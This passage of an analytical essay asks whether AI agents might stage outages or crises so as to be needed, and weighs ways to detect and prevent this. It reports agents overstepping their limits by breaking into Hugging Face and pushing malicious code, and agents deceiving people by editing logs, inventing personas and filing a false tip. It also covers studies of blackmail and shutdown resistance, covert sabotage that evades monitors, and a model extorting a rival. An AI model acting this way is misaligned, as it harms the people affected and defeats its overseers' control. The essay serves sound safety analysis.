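The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using that flaw, but they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify cheats. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such scorer, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the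 calculated flag.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
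| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The same model powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that its answers were deliberately false. But people at Hugging Face formed a similar impression from their own records. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

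The circumstances also make it unlikely that the agents wanted to be needed. Hugging Face wasn't their customer and didn't know who they were, so it couldn't have asked them for help, and damage there couldn't have made anyone more reliant on them.

The attack is more worrying as evidence about the agents' scruples. Many agents wrote that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. A few held back, including one that refused to join in and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this manipulation. Whether causing a crisis is worthwhile for an AI system depends partly on how averse it is to causing harm, and most of these agents seem to have had little aversion.

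### Breaking things to gain from the repair

On 4 July, a week before the attack, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the internal OpenAI service from which they download software. OpenAI describes the outage as a side effect of the traffic. Its staff, not the agents, dealt with the outage by taking the service offline, revoking the agents' login details and restricting the requests agents could make. As a result, the agents lost some of their access, at least for a few days.

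During the July tests, some agents tried to crash the programs they had to attack so that the system would load easier versions other agents had prepared. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed, and an agent that tried it would almost certainly fail its own task if the easier version didn't load.

This resembles the hospital scheme in that the agents caused a fault while trying to gain from the recovery. But an automatic process would have handled the recovery. The agents offered nobody relief, and success wouldn't have made anyone rely on them more, so they were closer to the office robot that tips over bins than to an agent trying to get its contract renewed.

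### Agents on the open internet

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a separate case at the institute later in July. AISI ran hacking exercises on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

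That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI isn't sure whether the agent thought the people it was deceiving were real or part of the exercise.

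Staging a crisis would also require managing people, and this agent failed to persuade a maintainer who looked closely at the code. AISI warns that the difference between failure and success was small in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* later reported that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its own agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. A false tip creates a problem for the police, but it gives them no reason to turn to the agent for help.

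### Could an agent do it without being caught?

The hospital's agent would need to hide its part in an outage for months. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, includes results from SHADE-Arena, which tests a related ability. Each task gives the model an ordinary job and a harmful one, with instructions to do both without arousing suspicion. A second model monitors its work, including its written reasoning. Mythos Preview completed the harmful job undetected in about 4 to 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and under 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both earlier models.

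A real schemer would attempt only the tasks it expected to get away with, so Anthropic also wrote prompts to make the model more selective. After much refinement, one prompt narrowed its attempts to a single task, where the monitor consistently missed them. But in a different test, on server software, the prompts led the model to make fewer attempts and choose the wrong ones, so a smaller share went undetected. A planner that misjudges its chance of discovery this badly would often get caught causing a crisis. Later models may well judge the risk better.

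These results also depend on a monitor that reads everything. On 27 June, a tool gave OpenAI's security staff an early warning of unusual activity by agents in an ExploitGym test, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. A hospital that only looks at its count of resolved outages would be easier to fool than either company.

The July attack suggests that a large group of agents could disrupt even a company that never gave them access. The incidents are weak evidence about larger crises, because breaking into servers doesn't require the laboratory work that Sable's plague would need, and none of these agents had to keep a damaged economy running afterwards.

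### Do models resist being replaced?

An agent that caused a crisis to stay in use would be acting on the prospect of being replaced. Two sets of experiments from 2025 tested whether agents act on that prospect.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed him. Some did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, so they weren't acting only to protect the goal.

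Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, had models solve simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some OpenAI models disabled the shutdown program so they could finish, occasionally after Palisade had explicitly told them to allow it to run.

Critics objected that both set-ups were contrived. The emails gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other ways to protect itself. Anthropic acknowledged this and said that it knew of no such case in real use. The shutdown tests had a different weakness, because they gave the model conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it finishing. When two researchers at Google DeepMind stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting, so at least part of the resistance came from unclear instructions.

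Neither experiment gave the models a way to make themselves needed. The executive had already decided, and the shutdown program didn't respond to good work. The results give some support to the idea, implied by the argument for instrumental goals, that a model may resist being replaced, but they don't show that it would think of causing a problem and then solving it.

Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic ran about 2,300 automated investigations of Mythos Preview, which looked for self-preservation among many other things, and reports improvement on nearly all its measures of safety. The model's tendency to favour itself or its developer was the lowest Anthropic had recorded. The remaining bias was mostly an occasional reluctance to disparage Anthropic, with no sign of loyalty to a particular version of the model. In the hospital case, an agent with a much stronger form of this bias would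 be more likely to stage an outage to benefit its supplier than to benefit itself.

Outside testers found a more relevant weakness in early versions of Mythos Preview. The model never sabotaged AI safety research unprompted, but when the testers placed it partway through a task where sabotage had already begun, one version continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, what it told people didn't match its reasoning. A hospital agent with this weakness might never start hiding a fault, but might keep hiding one if its logs showed that it had already begun.

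The Hugging Face attack offers limited evidence of how agents respond to the end of their own runs outside a test of self-preservation. Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs early because the results would help the others. One with a very large computing budget left objected that it would lose its chance, until other agents persuaded it. Another agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. Most of the agents whose reasoning the investigators quote thought they had already failed their task, so they had little to lose. Still, they didn't seem determined to keep running. Ending a run also leaves the model's weights intact, and Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that the difference between ending a run and losing the weights can affect a model's behavior.

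### A competitor made dependent

The closest documented behaviour comes from a business simulation. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on long tasks, had an early version of Mythos Preview run a vending-machine business against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The agents' instructions were to maximise their profits relative to the others. After a year, all but the most profitable would be shut down.

Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock. The model then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that a supplier hadn't billed it for. Neither of the other models did anything like this.

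The threat meets the first two parts of the three-part test, because the model would have caused the shortage and offered to prevent it. The third part is doubtful. The model wanted control over prices and could demand it because the competitor relied on the model, which makes the threat closer to extortion. The competitor also had no say in which business survived, so its dependence helped the model only by raising the model's relative profits.

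Even so, the model used another party's dependence as a means to an end, apparently without anyone suggesting it. A system that planned to make itself needed would have to be able to do the same. But there is good reason not to read more into the result, because the instructions rewarded ruthless competition and threatened the losers with shutdown, and cutting off a rival's supplies is a familiar tactic in business games. Andon Labs also tested an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic expects the final version would have behaved at least modestly better.

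### What is missing from the public record

The motives that investigators reported for the Hugging Face attack and the AISI runs did not include a wish to be needed. Neither investigation reported an agent causing a fault to get credit for repairing it.

So there could be many cases that nobody has noticed or explained. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list by the security company Manifold Security of 59 public incidents in which agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. For the other 45 or so, an outsider can't be confident why the agent acted as it did.

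Staged repairs would also rarely appear among public incidents. An agent makes the news when it breaks into a company or deletes somebody's data. If an agent causes a ten-minute outage at a hospital and then fixes it, the staff see an agent doing its job, and the outage goes into a maintenance log that journalists are unlikely to read. The lack of news reports is therefore only weak evidence that staged repairs don't happen.

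### An experiment that could settle part of it

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the hospital job in a simulated network. The simulation would produce its own faults on a fixed schedule and record every change the agent made, so the researchers would know which outages the agent had caused. The agent would need enough access to cause outages, but its instructions shouldn't hint that it could.

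The main comparison would be between agents paid for each incident they resolve and agents on a fixed budget, with both groups facing the same scheduled faults. Suppose each group ran for 500 simulated months. Agents on the fixed budget caused at least one outage in 10 of those months, all by accident, and agents paid per incident caused at least one in 30. If how agents were paid made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 experiments. With only 50 months per group, the same rates would give one month against three, a gap that chance could easily explain.

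Payment per incident could also lead to more accidental outages, because agents might work faster and make more changes. A third group would help to rule this out. These agents would also be paid per incident, but they would know that only faults on the simulation's own schedule counted. If haste explains the extra outages, this group should cause about as many. If the extra outages disappear, the agents paid for any incident were causing them for the payment.

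A fourth group would test more directly whether agents cause outages in order to be needed. These agents would receive a flat fee, but the hospital could drop them after a quiet year. Since repairs would earn them nothing extra, their only reason to cause an outage would be to persuade the hospital to keep them. In a further variation, suggested by the Vending-Bench instructions, some agents would learn that losing the contract means being shut down, and others only that the hospital will choose another supplier.

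The researchers should run each version both with agents that only read about the payment in their instructions and with agents trained on it. Moving the trained agents to a fixed budget afterwards would help separate habit from planning, since only a habit should continue after the payment ends. The researchers should also compare reported faults with actual ones to catch exaggeration, and check how often repaired faults come back to catch half-fixes.

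Agents might also behave better because they recognise that they're in a simulation. In one experiment, Mythos Preview was right 78 per cent of the time when asked to tell records of real use from records of tests. Realistic logs and long quiet periods would make the simulation harder to recognise, but testers still couldn't be sure that recognising it hadn't affected the agents' behaviour.

A simulation can miss rare behaviour even if the agents don't suspect they are being tested. If agents staged an outage in one month out of a thousand, an experiment with 500 simulated months would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. If the researchers saw no staged outages in those 500 months, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent a month. At that rate, a thousand hospitals would have about six staged outages every month.

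## Telling a manufactured problem from a real one, and making it less likely

Six staged outages a month across a thousand hospitals would be hard to find. If each hospital also has about six ordinary outages a month, anyone investigating a single outage has to start from a chance of only about one in a thousand that it was staged.

### What one clue is worth

Suppose an investigator notices that the agent repaired an outage within a minute of the alarm. An agent that caused a fault doesn't have to diagnose it, so quick repairs should be more common after staged outages. If the agent repairs 40 per cent of staged outages that quickly and 2 per cent of ordinary ones, a repair within a minute is twenty times as likely when the outage was staged.

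Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 outages are staged, and 40 of those are repaired quickly. Of the other 99,900, which are ordinary, 1,998 are also repaired quickly. So only 40 of the 2,038 quick repairs, or just under 2 per cent, followed a staged outage.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (chance of the clue if staged ÷ chance of the clue if not)

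The odds of staging start at 1 to 999, and a clue that is 20 times more likely in a staged crisis than in a real one raises them to 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50. A single clue would have to be 999 times more likely in a staged crisis to make the odds even. Two clues that are each 20 times more likely would raise the probability of staging to about 29 per cent, but only if they are independent. A quick repair and a short outage are nearly the same fact, so the second adds little evidence.

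The starting probability affects the result as much as the clue does. If the supplier trained the agent by rewarding it for each repair, the investigator might reasonably start at one in twenty, and the same quick repair would raise the probability to just over half.

### Clues that discriminate better

The hospital can get a stronger clue from an experiment. For 13 of the next 26 weeks, chosen at random, it could withdraw the agent's permission to change settings and have staff make the repairs. Suppose the network has 27 outages in the weeks when the agent has permission and 9 in the weeks when it doesn't. That split is about 110 times more likely if the agent's access triples the outage rate than if it has no effect, and the hospital can repeat the test.

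A clumsy agent would also cause outages only in the systems it can access. To separate clumsiness from staging, the hospital can leave the agent's access unchanged and stop rewarding it for repairs. If outages then fall, clumsiness is a poor explanation, though the agent might have been causing them by rushing to make more repairs. If outages don't fall, the agent may still have learned to cause them in training, because a learned habit can continue after the reward is removed. To find out, the supplier would have to compare versions of the agent trained on different rewards.

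An investigator can also replay an outage by loading the network's earlier settings into a simulated copy and running the copy with and without the agent's changes. If the copy fails only with the changes, the agent caused the outage. Replay requires good records and an accurate copy, and it doesn't show why the agent made the changes.

These methods work best when an agent manufactures problems often. An agent that stages one outage in ten years would probably pass the access test, and an agent that plans ahead and knows about the test could wait for it to end.

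Sometimes the evidence is misleading because the problem is worst where the system is absent. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional variation on *AI 2027*, Agent-4 escapes and spreads its weights around the world. It helps hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates because it expects desperate governments to hand over more power. Some governments then use it for cyberdefence and policing, and crime falls sharply. Anyone comparing these countries with the rest would conclude that Agent-4 reduces crime, even though it has been helping the criminals.

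Similarly, a hospital agent could leave behind a program that breaks the network once staff remove the agent. The rise in outages would look like proof of the agent's value, so staff would have to trace the new outages to their cause instead of relying on the count.

### When the warning is true

A hospital that stopped using its agent after every quick repair would be wrong in about 49 cases out of 50. Ignoring the agent's warnings could be a worse mistake. Suppose it costs €500 to check a warning that the storage system is about to fail, and €200,000 if the system fails when nobody has prepared. Checking is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.25 per cent chance (500/200,000) of being true, so the hospital can be right to check even if it distrusts the agent almost completely.

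Checking gets expensive if the agent raises thousands of alarms, so the hospital may want to penalise false ones. If the agent earns 1 point for a true warning and loses *w* points for a false one, it gains by giving a warning whenever the chance of a fault is above

*w* / (1 + *w*)

If the penalty for a false alarm were 1 point, the agent would not report any fault it considered less than 50 per cent likely. To match the hospital's threshold of 0.25 per cent, the penalty has to be about 1/400 of a point. But awarding a point for a true warning brings back the original problem, because an agent with enough access can make its warnings come true.

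### Separating diagnosis from repair

The hospital could have one agent diagnose problems and another repair them. The diagnosing agent would then gain no repair work by exaggerating. For the same reason, some countries stop doctors from selling the medicines they prescribe.

Separating diagnosis from repair does less to prevent an agent from creating faults. The repairing agent still has permission to change settings, and if it earns a point per repair, it can cut the pharmacy off at night and wait for a correct diagnosis. Separation prevents this only if the diagnosing agent also looks for the fault's cause. The diagnosing agent must not earn points for each fault it finds, or it will have a reason to report too many. Handing over the work also takes time, which matters when a ward can't see its drug orders.

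### Second opinions

If both agents are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the hospital's agent wrongly reports a fault in 5 per cent of healthy networks, and a second system has the same error rate. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.25 per cent of healthy networks. If the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong about 2.5 per cent, so the second opinion will remove only half of the false alarms.

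Using a different developer's model helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This overlap was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and it was also higher between more accurate models. A hospital that wants independent errors may therefore have to accept a less accurate second system.

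*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model grading others' answers gives higher scores to models that resemble it. A second system might therefore rate the hospital agent's reports too favorably without any intention to help it. Both papers study unintentional mistakes, so they don't show whether two models would share an interest in keeping a hospital worried.

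A second AI system's opinion would not help if the two systems colluded, even if they made completely different mistakes. The AI Futures scenario includes an elaborate attempt to prevent collusion. The American president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other, and officials isolate the copies used in the tests from all other copies. Elara-3 is trustworthy and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president still has Agent-4 shut down.

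In this part of the story, the two systems don't collude and the second opinion is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter because people can't tell which system to believe. Later, Agent-4 contacts Elara-3 directly and they secretly agree to divide outer space, though Elara-3 reports the talks to the White House. The scenario is fictional, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages when they were supposed to be working separately. A hospital that uses two systems should at least make sure they share no storage where they could leave each other messages.

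### Measurements the agent can't alter

If the agent writes the maintenance log, it can describe a staged outage however it likes. AISI's investigators saw an agent edit its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The hospital could instead put a small device on each ward that sends a test message every minute and stores the results where the agent has no permission to write. It could also have the network equipment send a copy of every settings change to the same place.

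The test messages would expose an agent that reported a near-collapse when only a few messages an hour were going missing. The record of changes would help expose staged outages, if somebody reads it. Neither would prevent staged outages, because a device that accurately records ten minutes without a connection also confirms that there was something to repair. The hospital also needs someone other than the agent to maintain the devices.

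### Paying for a working network

With accurate measurements, the agent can be scored on how many hours the network works, so a staged outage lowers its score. The hospital's staff can explain this rule to a supplier in one sentence.

An hours-based score also has weaknesses. The agent may put off a necessary update because installing it takes the network down for twenty minutes. Power cuts and damaged cables also lower the score, so the supplier may want a higher fee to cover bad luck. And the agent can still exaggerate how many failures it prevented. If it reports preventing 400 last year, the measuring devices show only that the network worked, and the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the agent to judge the claim.

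### The vase on the conveyor belt

Researchers meet the same difficulty when they try to train agents not to do unnecessary damage. They subtract a penalty from the reward, based on how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline:

reward for the task − β × (distance from the baseline)

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that a badly chosen baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work.

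In one small simulated world, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Suppose the agent also loses 2 points for each step on which the world differs from a baseline in which it did nothing all along. The vase breaks in that baseline, so keeping it safe counts as a difference. If the agent rescues the vase with 18 steps left, leaving it safe earns 50 − 36 = 14 points. Putting it back on the belt one step later earns about 48, and the vase breaks.

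Krakovna and colleagues tried eight versions of the penalty with this baseline. Under five of them, the agent rescued the vase and then put it back. An agent with no penalty nearly always left the vase safe, so the penalty caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

Using the starting state as the baseline solves this problem, but it can lead an agent to block changes that people want to make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because an eaten dish is a change from the starting state. A hospital agent with that baseline might block staff from replacing old equipment.

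A better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing a rescue. All eight penalties worked in the vase world with this baseline. But a vase placed on a conveyor belt doesn't break until it reaches the end, and a change to a hospital's settings on Monday may cause an outage on Thursday. To catch delayed harm, the method has to simulate the future both with and without the action.

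The experiments used a perfect simulator for this, and Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure isn't practical beyond such tiny worlds. They also point out that doing nothing can be a bad baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee carries no penalty by comparison. Similarly, if a hospital can't run its network without the agent, almost anything the agent does looks harmless compared with its absence. The penalty also misses an agent that prolongs a fault by leaving it alone, since doing nothing is the baseline.

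### Shorter horizons

An agent that causes an outage to win a contract renewal accepts a loss now for a gain later. Training it only on immediate reward should remove that incentive, but would also discourage some useful work. The agent would still have a reason to restart a frozen server, but not to repair the faulty program, because the benefits of the repair come over the following months.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep the useful foresight. Training still ignores later rewards, but it adds to the immediate reward a score for how much an overseer expects the action to help later. The overseer can approve the repair because it should prevent future freezes. If the agent cuts off the pharmacy, it loses points for the outage and gets no credit for a renewal 200 steps later. It would gain only if the overseer approved of the cutoff.

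The method does not remove cheating that is rewarded within a single step, which *MONA* describes as easier to deal with. For example, an agent could still impress the overseer with an alarming report, so the method would do more to prevent staged outages than exaggeration. It also limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see. Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that selection among versions can favour behaviour that short-sighted training doesn't reward, so a supplier that keeps whichever versions hospitals renew could undo some of the benefit.

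### Practising without the agent

Banks often require staff in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks of leave, because some frauds need daily attention and come to light when someone else does the work. For a similar reason, a hospital could run its network without the agent one weekend a month. It would also find out which repairs its staff can no longer do and whether another product can read the settings.

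Regular drills make a crisis less useful to a planning agent. In the earlier example, an agent that caused a crisis lost 1 point in any case and another 90 if people found out, and gained 10 if they didn't. Causing one was worthwhile if the chance of discovery was below 9 per cent. If practised staff could handle most outages themselves and an undiscovered crisis gained the agent only 2 points, the threshold would fall to 1/92, or about 1 per cent.

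Drills are poor evidence of whether the agent is causing outages, though. A hospital with six outages a month will have none on about two-thirds of weekends, so a quiet drill could easily be chance. A bad weekend might mean that the agent was preventing trouble, that the staff are out of practice, or that the agent left behind something that caused the trouble. Drills also put patients at some risk, and hospitals will be tempted to hold them only when little is happening.

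### Would the law bring a case to light?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on incidents involving the most capable AI models, but these laws don't require a report from a hospital that finds a staged outage, or from a supplier that builds its agent on somebody else's model. The laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same basic template, place the duty to report on the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

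The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

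A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's January 2026 bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, use the same four categories.

A ten-minute outage that harms nobody fits none of the categories of incident that California's law requires developers to report. If a patient died because the pharmacy was unreachable, the developer might have to report a loss of control, but the law doesn't define that term. If the AI hid the cause from the hospital, that wouldn't count as deception, because the fourth category covers only deceiving the developer. Even a thousand staged outages might not qualify together as a catastrophe, because the threshold applies to a single incident.

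The laws fit the published scenarios better. Agent-5's fake tool for inspecting its own reasoning would probably fall under the fourth category, and Sable's plague would easily exceed the death threshold. But a developer can report only what it knows about, and in the book the authorities blame a human researcher for the virus.

| State | Deadline for reporting an incident | Reporting duty begins | Yearly independent audit |
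| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 | No |
| New York | 72 hours | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois | 72 hours | January 2027 | From January 2028 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms the 72-hour limit in the version the governor signed in March. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the starting date for reports in Illinois. All three states set a 24-hour limit if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

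The European Union's AI Act also defines serious incidents by their results, which include death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents, but an outage that the agent reverses after ten minutes would not count unless it hurt someone.

An audit might find problems that incident reports miss. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results, so the auditor earns nothing extra by inventing faults. It may still want the developer to hire it again the next year. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law's requirements, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would probably notice a reward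 for each repair only if that plan covered such rewards.

Outsiders will have little chance to look for patterns in incident reports, because all three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests and the states will publish only anonymised summaries. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's law also gives companies that test models no protection from retaliation if they make a report. A tester who noticed an agent causing faults would therefore take a risk by telling the state.

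Congress may also limit what states can require. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November letting more protective state laws stand.
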